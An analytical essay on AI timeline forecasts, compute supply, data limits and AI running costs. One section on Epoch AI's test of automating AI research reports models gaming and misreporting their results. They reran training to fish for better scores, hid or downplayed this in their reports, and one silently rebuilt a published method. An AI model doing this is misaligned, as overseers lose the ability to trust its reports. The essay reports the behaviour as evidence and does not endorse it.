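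Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets users enter their own assumptions. With the original defaults, which included a requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, the model reached full automation around 2040. Barnett found that removing the effects of partial automation delayed this by about 13 years, to 2053.

The model probably exaggerates how smoothly this would happen, because it assumes that AI starts doing every task it can do as soon as it is trained. If laboratories and chip designers took a year or two to adopt each new AI system, each round of the feedback loop would take longer. Davidson expected adoption in research to be fairly quick. Two of the three feedback effects arise in research, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would affect his result less.

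### How the dates moved

| Forecast | Year made | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report | 2020 | Median near 2050 |
| Cotra's revised view | 2022 | 2040 |
| Davidson's model | 2023 | Median about 2043 |
| Barnett's overall view | 2023 | Median 2045 |
| Crox's update of Davidson's model | 2025 | Mean 2030, conservative case 2035 |

The dates refer to different events. Davidson and Crox forecast the automation of all economic tasks, while Barnett defined transformative AI mainly by a jump in world output or energy use. His date also allows for regulation, war and other delays. Without substantial delays, he expected transformative AI by about 2038.

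The first revisions came before the AI boom. Someone who worked on the engineering of Davidson's model wrote, in a discussion of Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, that the model's basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later, so Davidson's earlier date was not simply a reaction to ChatGPT's success.

In his 2025 update, Crox used Epoch AI's data to raise the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, and he also allowed for a later slowdown. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. To get threefold growth in efficiency each year, Crox had research input grow 2.4-fold, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. The faster growth in effective compute alone brought full automation forward from 2040 to late 2034.

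He also lowered the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He estimated that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's assumption that going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude. This change alone gave a date of 2032, and the two changes together gave late 2028. The mean of 2030 is later because it includes a conservative case, in which progress slows severely and the requirement is 10^35 FLOP.

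The 2030 result depends on both faster growth and a lower requirement, and the lower requirement by itself moved the date more. Astral Codex Ten leaves it out when describing the result as what Davidson's model gives with Epoch's numbers. The lower requirement is also the less well supported of the two changes. Crox admits that the share of research AI can automate is hard to measure, and an estimate of 2.5 percent could easily be several times too high or too low. His aggressive case, which assumed that 10 percent was already automated in 2024, predicted that AI would do every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

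### Whether one parameter ruined the forecast

Alexander judges that the method of Cotra's report was sound but that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". The parameter he means is algorithmic progress. The size of the gap in 2020 shows how much it mattered. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP that year, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude more.

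| Growth rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Year the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 2.4-fold | 2050 |
| Epoch's rate for physical compute only | 4.7-fold | 2037 |
| Epoch's rate for algorithms only | 5.7-fold | 2035 |
| Epoch's rates for both | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

Correcting only the assumption about algorithmic progress moves the forecast 15 years earlier. The effect is nearly as large in Cotra's full projection, which allowed for an early jump in budgets. With her own figures for money and hardware but threefold algorithmic progress, the gap closes around 2032 instead of in the mid-2040s. Alexander is therefore right that one correction would have brought her forecast close to those people make now.

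The corrected forecast agrees with other current forecasts, but they could all be wrong, so the agreement doesn't show that the medium-horizon anchor was right. Developments since 2020 have tested Cotra's account of supply but have provided little evidence about R, except at its low end.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued instead that the 2020 forecast was too late mainly because it left out the acceleration that AI itself would cause, which Davidson later added. That omission explains why Davidson's date was earlier than Cotra's, but not why Cotra's growth rates were wrong. Algorithms were already improving about threefold a year before AI did much of the research, and Alexander wrote in February 2026 that self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect.

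Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research made a more useful criticism. Astral Codex Ten reports that he thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for the fall in computing prices and for algorithmic progress. Both affect when supply would meet the requirement, and the model's range for the requirement itself spanned many orders of magnitude. As a result, the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely. With a proper range for algorithmic progress, its median might still have been 2050, but it would have given early dates a higher probability.

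Karnofsky defended a more modest use of the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the specific criticisms people had raised with him but still found the method valuable. His position is reasonable for the 2040s. A 15-year error makes a forecast of 2050 nearly useless to someone planning for 2035, but if the error came from underestimating growth, it strengthens the claim that supply would be ample by 2045.

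### Whether forecasters are still too slow

People continued to underestimate AI after Cotra's report. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on a forecasting panel, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

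| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

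The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. He had given that a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

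He attributes his early errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise over time. When a score is low, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so a score that hardly seems to move may be about to climb quickly.

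"Almost everyone" is somewhat too strong. Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that most of the median forecasts were good. Respondents expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7. They were also about right on a test of AI research engineering, but underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. These forecasts covered a shorter period than most of Todd's, so a wrong growth rate had less time to compound.

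Forecasters were also more accurate about the economy than about benchmarks. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. The record is therefore good evidence that people underestimate progress in mathematics and programming while investment is growing fast. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will transform the economy, and almost no evidence about how fast computing power would grow after investment levels off.

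### How much depends on cheaper chips

According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. This objection applies more to the 2040s than to the forecasts above. Moore's law originally described the growing number of transistors on a chip, but here it means that computing keeps getting cheaper. If that continues indefinitely, computing power will eventually exceed any finite requirement, even one as large as the computation performed by all of evolution. The comparisons with brains and genomes would then affect only the date when that happens.

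Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that a model can still be useful by calculating a date from them. He adds that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. He credits nostalgebraist with the broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers its author hardly studied. Nostalgebraist had mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. The complaint about Cotra was "that she spent time on the wrong things", not that she admitted to having studied algorithmic progress little.

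Alexander's reply works well for forecasts of 2030, because most of the growth until 2028 comes from higher spending, and a few years without cheaper chips would delay the result only slightly. On Nesov's assumptions, spending will have been flat for more than a decade by the 2040s, so larger training runs and the experiments behind better algorithms will both depend on cheaper computing.

In the 2045 example, if price-performance stopped improving in 2028 while budgets stayed flat, but algorithms still improved 1.34-fold a year, the chance that supply meets the need would fall from 89 to 66 percent. If algorithms also stopped improving, as the model of Whitfill and colleagues implies they eventually would, the chance would be 38 percent, the same as in 2028.

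## What else is needed besides training compute

The 89 percent chance for 2045 covers only the supply of computing power. It is conditional on premise 3, that the project would have everything else it needs. By late 2026, two old worries about that premise had eased. Developers had found a partial substitute for scarce text, and AI cost far less than people for the tasks it could do. But AI was still much weaker at work whose results are slow or hard to check, including original research, and larger computing budgets had not fixed that.

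### Necessary, sufficient or scarcest

Cotra's forecast relies on the claim that computing power is the scarcest input to transformative AI. Everything else must be ready, or nearly so, by the year a developer can first afford R. Otherwise that year is a poor forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. The claim falls between saying that R is necessary, meaning that no project can succeed with less, and saying that it is sufficient, meaning that every project with that much would succeed.

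One reader thought Karnofsky had overstated how much the need for researchers, experiments and a workable form of trial and error could hold a project back. The reader argued that a developer spending billions of dollars on computing can also pay for data and salaries, and that because many different achievements would be transformative, the other inputs would have to fall short for all of them to prevent transformative AI. Karnofsky had written that the forecast assumes sufficient computing power would be enough for transformative AI. In response, he softened this to say that transformative AI would likely follow.

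The reader's reply is convincing about anything money can buy, but weaker on trial and error, because a single difficulty could block many tasks at once. If nobody can easily tell whether a research plan or a business strategy was good, even a rich developer can't give a model millions of graded tries at either. As Karnofsky says, developers would have several decades to find a way round this.

The scarcest input can also change over time. In the middle case for 2045, effective compute exceeds Barnett's central estimate of the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude. If compute is that plentiful and transformative AI still doesn't exist, something else is probably missing. The other inputs therefore matter more the more confident a forecaster is that computing power will be plentiful in the 2040s.

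### How much text a large run would want

Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that developers will run out of natural text at about the time their budgets stop growing. His argument starts from the fact that many recent language models are sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters to process each token. Compared with a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, a sparse model needs less computation to reach a given performance, but more text.

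For dense models, researchers first found that about 20 training tokens per parameter makes the best use of training compute. Meta later measured about 40 in a larger run. For a model that uses one parameter in 32 at a time, the best ratio is about six times the dense one, or about 240 tokens per active parameter using Meta's figure.

Training takes roughly six FLOP per active parameter per token. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the amount of text a run wants is therefore

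tokens = √(40 × training FLOP).

The first two rows below are Nesov's. The third applies the same rule to the 2045 run that his growth rate implies.

| Year of run | Training FLOP | Tokens wanted | Passes through 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 × 10^27 | 400 trillion | 4 |
| 2028 | 5 × 10^28 | 1,400 trillion | 14 |
| 2045 | 1.5 × 10^31 | 24,000 trillion | about 240 |

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, much of it poor-quality text. The developers of two open models released in 2025 reported training them on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens.

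Repeating text helps up to a point. In one set of experiments, five passes through the same data were nearly as good as five times as much new data, and up to 15 passes were still somewhat useful. The 2028 run would be near that limit and the 2045 run far beyond it. But those experiments used fewer than a trillion tokens. A participant in the discussion of Nesov's post suspected that much larger collections already repeat the same ideas in different words, in which case further passes would lose value sooner.

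A developer short of text could still do a large training run, but would get less from the computation. Developers could use denser models, which need less text, or train on video. People learn from far less text than language models do, so the shortage isn't inevitable. Nesov accepts this, but points out that learning as efficiently as people do would take new methods, which nobody can promise by a given year.

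### Training on tasks that a computer can check

The most important substitute for more human writing so far is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, in which developers reward a model for correct attempts. The model generates its own training text, so developers need a supply of problems and ways to check the answers.

In 2025 Nesov doubted that this would scale. In an experiment he cited, models trained this way did better than their earlier versions when they had only a few tries at each problem. With enough tries, somewhere between 8 and 400 depending on the benchmark, the earlier versions solved more. This suggested that the training mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. He expected the question to be largely settled by 2028.

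Progress since then is evidence against the pessimistic reading, at least in mathematics and programming, where scores have risen much faster than most forecasters expected. It doesn't prove that the training creates new abilities, because the starting models have improved too. But a method that could only refine the abilities models had in 2025 would probably have stopped producing gains by now.

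It is less clear how far these gains carry over to other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because success is ill-defined or, as with choosing a new research direction, takes a long time to confirm.

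Results on freelance work are more encouraging. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio, and people judge whether a client would accept the result as at least equal to a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 percent in mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 that November. No program can grade an animation the way it grades a proof, so these gains show that AI is improving outside the easily checked subjects too, although it still fails on most of the projects.

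### Training one model and running millions

Enough computing power to train a transformative model may not be enough to run it widely. The 2045 run of 1.5 × 10^31 FLOP would take about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP/s for three and a half months. If the finished model needed 10^16 FLOP/s, as Cotra assumed, the same chips could then run about 160 million copies of it. If it needed 10^21 FLOP/s, they could run only 1,600, which would be too few artificial workers to transform an economy.

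In their 2023 estimate, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten events that would all have to happen by 2043 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. They gave the lowest probability to the event concerning running costs.

| What has to happen | Probability | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the basic algorithms | 60% | AI still struggled with driving and radiology |
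| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | Many skills take years of practice in the real world |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Matching a brain would have cost at least $250,000 an hour |
| Robots become cheap and capable | 60% | Robots were far worse than human bodies |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | The number of chips needed is very uncertain |
| Regulation doesn't stop progress | 70% | Fear of job losses and threats to national security |
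| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Advanced AI might advise its makers to slow down |
| War doesn't stop progress | 70% | China might invade Taiwan, where most AI chips are made |
| Pandemics don't stop progress | 90% | Engineered diseases become easier to make |
| No severe depression stops progress | 95% | Investors might withdraw |

The product of these ten numbers is 0.4 percent.

The second event concerns how long learning takes. People learn complex jobs through one experience after another, over 20 or 30 years. Faster chips can't shorten that if each step depends on how the last one turned out in the real world. A cook who adjusts a recipe after each attempt, for example, has to wait for each dish to cook. An AI that first became possible in the late 2030s and learned exactly as people do would therefore miss the deadline.

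The 16 percent for running costs comes from the following argument.

1. Cotra's figure for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add about three orders of magnitude because researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one real neuron. They add two more because a neuron has to "decide" whether to fire about 100 times a second, even if it fires only once. This gives 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s.
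2. An H100 did about 10^15 useful FLOP/s in 2023, and they assume it could cost $2.50 an hour at scale. Matching a brain would take 100,000 to a million of them, or $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.
3. Getting to $25, with some money left for training and robots, takes an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude. They expect about two from better hardware.
4. The other three have to come from AI that needs only a thousandth of the brain's computation. They give an 80 percent chance that the true requirement lies within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction. A bell curve of that width puts about 17 percent of the probability below a thousandth, close to their figure.

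The hardware forecast is unremarkable, with price-performance growing 1.4-fold a year, or by 2.2 orders of magnitude in 15 years. The result depends much more on the estimates of how much computation a brain does and how much AI needs in comparison.

### Objections to the 0.4 percent

Critics objected that the events are not independent. Low running costs and mass production of chips, for example, are likely to occur together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had allowed for this, and they are right about the arithmetic. The probability that several events all happen is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on, whether or not the events are related. They would have put the chance of the necessary growth in chips and power much lower than 46 percent if they had not assumed that the earlier steps succeeded.

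Such conditional probabilities are harder to estimate than to define. For depressions, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a historical rate of about 10 percent per 20 years and assumed that half would delay AI past 2043. Critics replied that a world about to automate nearly all work would probably have fewer depressions than usual, and that investors would abandon AI last. One critic estimated a 10 percent chance that a financial crisis would seriously delay AI.

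In their defence, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that only a system's predecessors can help build the factories needed to train it. This does limit how much the earlier steps can help, but the predecessors would already be very capable in the 2030s, and the critics doubted that the later probabilities fully accounted for them.

Shocks also appear on the list only as obstacles, but a war over Taiwan could lead governments to spend much more on AI. In the discussion, one of the two authors gave roughly a 20 percent chance that an invasion would make transformative AI more likely.

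Small errors of this kind have a large effect when repeated across ten steps. If the chance of failure at every step were half what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated, the product would be 12 percent instead of 0.4 percent. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result, and they invite readers to substitute their own. Some critics called the approach a fallacy, since anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Others answered that businesses successfully use the same method to predict how many visitors will become customers. Using many steps is not a problem if the conditional probabilities are good.

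A critic argued that AI could learn quickly because developers can run thousands of copies at once and combine what they learn. Even 10,000 consecutive one-hour rounds of practice would take little more than a year. One of the authors replied that real-world feedback would remain slow and expensive, as it had been for self-driving cars, but said he was open to a higher figure. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggest that models struggle to improve at a hard task through repeated attempts.

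The most damaging objection is that the estimate of the brain's computation is too high. If matching a brain took 10^20 FLOP/s or more, computers should have been very poor at vision, yet they had matched people on a range of visual tasks with perhaps a millionth of the computation that this estimate implies for the visual cortex. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders denied assuming that AI must copy neurons in detail, and their wide range allows for much more efficient designs. But the range is centred on the brain estimate, which is at least 1,000 times the top of the range Carlsmith found plausible.

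If the same bell curve were centred on Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the chance of affordable running costs would rise from 16 percent to about 80, and the product of all ten probabilities would rise to 2 percent. Even if the first three events were certain, the combined probability of the other seven would be only 10 percent. Most of the remaining doubt is about robots, factories, politics and the 2043 deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered transformative AI rather likely by 2100.

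### What AI work costs in 2026

Developers now sell AI work by the token, so we can compare its price with wages. In December 2025, Ord made this comparison in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using METR's data on software tasks. He divided the cost of running a model on a task by the time a person would need to do it. AI agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at the task lengths where they were cheapest, compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer.

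Agents became much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks that take a person 90 minutes, and it failed half of them. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that part of the improvement in time horizons came from unsustainable spending, though he warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were rough estimates and might be several times too high.

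A later analysis of METR's data found the opposite: the best models completed tasks near their 50 percent time horizons for about 3 percent of what a person would cost, and this share had not risen as the models improved. Limiting the models to 1/32 of the human cost hardly slowed the growth of time horizons. Ord had divided the budget a model needs for its longest successful tasks by a shorter time horizon. For GPT-5, this implied a budget of more than $10 for tasks of one to two hours, while the typical successful attempt cost $1.29.

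The later figure is a better guide to what a company would pay, because a company can stop an attempt that gets too expensive. It is probably somewhat too low, since the tasks models succeed at tend to be the cheap ones.

Three percent of $120 an hour is $3.60, which buys less than an hour and a half on one H100 at the chip price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. AI would then be using an average of about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s to do an hour of human work, nearly five orders of magnitude less than the bottom of their range for the brain. The comparison is crude, because prices include profit and newer chips do more per dollar, but neither is likely to account for a factor of tens of thousands.

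Running costs are therefore not the obstacle they appeared to be in 2023, at least for software. Tasks that AI can't yet do might need far more computation, and the figure excludes robots. Total spending can be high even when each task is cheap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. One person can direct many agents, so cheap AI work may increase the demand for chips.

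### Whether computing power can buy research

Premise 3 would be much safer if computing power could be turned directly into new methods, because a developer with enough chips could then produce whatever ideas were missing. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the researchers chose a training method that people had recently published and asked models that had never seen it to invent something as good.

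The human method came from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives the model a single score for each attempt, which doesn't show where it went wrong. The human method also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a program that crashed, to identify which parts of the model's answer to change.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after accounting for slower training and excluding changes outside the task. Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought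 no real improvement.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their own notes show that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. A person would have to check all such work, which reduces the benefit of automating it.

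Tests of newer models showed that a lack of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper during training. Astra partly rebuilt the published method without saying so and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. In a separate trial, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

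This is one test with one target, and the comparison is somewhat biased against the models. Epoch chose a human project that had succeeded, while many fail, so an ordinary research team with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched it either. Stronger models have since come out. The test is better evidence about carrying out research than about originality, because even models that had the answer fell short.

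Other tests found similar weaknesses. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. They rejected both. R&D World reports that one agent stopped seven hours early, just after its own automated reviewer rejected its paper again. Another spent its entire $3,000 budget in little more than two days, with about 100 hours left. The agents failed in nearly all the same ways when run with different software.

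Agents do much better when they have a single number to improve, though the starting point matters. Agents have beaten human experts at tasks like shortening the training of a small language model, which the company Prime Intellect had agents do from a baseline that people had already improved on. METR (2026) started its agents from a recent human record in a similar contest, where it estimated that a further 1 percent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. The best agents made real progress at first, but people became better value once the budget passed about $3,000. For most of the agents, 70 to 90 percent of spending went on experiments, so even cheap artificial researchers need a lot of computing power.

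These failures are compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, because people at Anthropic still choose the questions, and AI can speed up the programming and testing without being able to run a project alone. Similarly, according to Udinmwen, OpenAI reports that in its own work, its agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed three-quarters of the hardest programming tasks related to inference.

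Research ability is therefore a separate limit for now, and people supply most of it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that if agents do become good researchers, they may run into other limits, such as the need to collect data from real-world experiments. None of this makes a permanent barrier likely, since human researchers invented the method in Epoch's test and can invent others. But if transformative AI still hasn't arrived by 2040, researchers will have worked for another 14 years, with help from AI at least as good as that of 2026, without finding what was missing. More computing power would then allow more experiments, but nobody could predict from the number of FLOP when one would succeed.

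## Total capacity and the share that one training run gets

If every AI chip running at the start of 2026 had worked on one model for five months, the training run would have used about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's run, the largest known, used less than a sixtieth of that. The other chips belonged to other companies or did other work, so the size of the largest run depends on both how much computing power exists and how people divide it.

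### From the world's chips to one run

Four factors connect the world total to a single run:

Training FLOP = world capacity × developer's share × run's share × utilization × running time.

World capacity is installed capacity, measured in FLOP/s. The developer's share is the part of it that one developer uses, and the run's share is the part of the developer's chips that work on the run. With the estimates for the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the calculation for GPT-6 Astra goes roughly as follows:

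1. The world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation. At 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, their top speed was 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s.
2. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them, or 11 percent, which leaves 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.
3. If the run used 100,000 newer chips, each as fast as 2.5 H100s, it took 15 percent of OpenAI's computing power, or 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.
4. At 30 percent utilization, the chips averaged 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
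5. Over five months, or 1.3 × 10^7 seconds, they performed 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

This is very close to the published estimate of 9.4 × 10^26, but the match is partly luck, because the five-month run length is a guess. A three-month run would give about 6 × 10^26. The world total is also uncertain, because it assumes that chips enter use three months after they are sold. A six-month delay would reduce it to 12 million.

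An AI developer can have much less computing power than its parent company owns. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but about half of that went to its cloud business, and some of the rest ran products such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used slightly less than half of Google's total.

Utilization depends on the kind of training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for initial training but only 1 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, because generating text uses the chips less efficiently than training on it. As developers do more reinforcement learning, the same chips will perform fewer FLOP in the same time.

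The table keeps the world total, the utilization and the five months fixed and changes only the two shares.

| Who does the run | Developer's share of the world | Run's share of the developer's chips | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 100% | 100% | 6 × 10^28 |
| A developer with half the world's chips | 50% | 50% | 1.5 × 10^28 |
| OpenAI, with all other work stopped | 11% | 100% | 7 × 10^27 |
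| OpenAI, as in the example | 11% | 15% | 10^27 |
| A small developer | 1% | 10% | 6 × 10^25 |

The same chips can therefore produce runs that differ in size by a factor of a thousand. Raising both shares from their 2026 levels to 100 percent would make the largest run about 64 times bigger, and any further increase would require more chips, better utilization or more time. The largest run could also shrink by any factor, since a developer can choose not to do a run at all.

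An earlier forecast shows how much the run's share matters. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projected a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP between July 2025 and February 2026. He multiplied a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents by a 9 percent share for the leading developer, both close to Epoch AI's later estimates. But he also assumed the run would use 40 percent of the developer's chips for eight months. By mid-2026 the largest run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and even GPT-6 Astra's was only a quarter the size of the one Dean projected. On the guesses in the worked example, Dean's run used 2.6 times as many chips as GPT-6 Astra's and lasted 1.6 times as long.

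### How developers divide their computing power

In 2024 OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on computing, about $5 billion of it on research and development. Epoch AI estimated that about $500 million, a tenth of the research budget, paid for final training runs, the ones that directly produced the models OpenAI released. The rest of that budget went to experiments, synthetic data (text that models generate for training) and unreleased models. The largest final run, for GPT-4.5, used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At about $2 per chip per hour, the middle of those ranges gives a cost of around $400 million.

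Later figures for other developers show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic, which Epoch AI took from press reports, are less certain.

| Developer and period | Research and development | Inference | Research share of the two | Final runs as a share of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
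| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 10% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion | about $7 billion | 56% | unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | unknown |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 23% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12% |

OpenAI's inference figure for 2025 is a reported total of $16 billion minus a research budget that Epoch AI gives as a projection. The OpenAI figures leave out the computing that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. For the two Chinese companies, the last column covers a slightly different period from the others.

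These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while developers wait between runs or fix failed jobs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than one spent on a final run.

A bigger research budget doesn't guarantee a bigger run, as OpenAI's choice with GPT-5 showed. A developer could also make a run several times larger by doing fewer experiments. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the leaders should be able to cut back on experiments because they can learn from others what works. MiniMax's high share is consistent with this, though Z.ai's is not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. It matters for the 2040s because a developer using well-understood methods might then need fewer experiments for each final run.

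*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 64 percent of its computing power for research on making AI more capable and 19 percent for serving customers. Larsen and Dean invented these numbers to illustrate a form of public disclosure that they want developers to adopt.

The table shows OpenAI moving towards inference between 2024 and 2025. This shift may have reversed since. Dylan Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, discussed a move from inference back to research as developers get closer to AI that can improve itself.

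### What draws chips towards inference

Serving customers now brings in far more than it costs. Patel estimates that a megawatt of computing costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and that Anthropic earns up to $50 million a year from each megawatt it uses to serve its models. The chips in the GPT-6 Astra example would draw about 280 megawatts. At $50 million per megawatt, they could have earned nearly $6 billion in the same five months, if there had been enough customers to keep them busy. A developer planning a large run has to weigh that lost revenue as well as the cost of the chips.

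The number of customers has been growing fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Some owners have found it worthwhile to rent chips to a competitor. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre (equivalent to about 300,000 H100s) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

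Agents that work for hours need more computing power than chatbots do, partly because they produce more text and partly because each token takes more computation. To produce a token, the chips have to process a stored record of everything earlier in the session, which gets longer as the agent works. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the size of this effect by supposing that all of Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025, about 40 percent of world supply, ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long agent session.

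Models that reason at length before answering add to the demand. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, scored 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. According to Epoch AI, the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the computation of GPT-4o's initial training. But part of the gain came from the longer reasoning, which takes extra computation for every question.

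In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Its evidence on demand was indirect. It based the growth rate on the number of tokens that Google and other providers process, which is weak evidence of the size of the models involved. One estimate of the level of demand was based on the assumption that every software engineer who used AI daily used as many tokens as engineers at Meta or Apple. This gave a range of 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, so demand might have been well below capacity or already above it for long sessions.

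Supply has since grown faster than that estimate. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Newer chips have better memory and better connections to other chips, as well as higher speed. If demand really grows tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to supply would still double every year.

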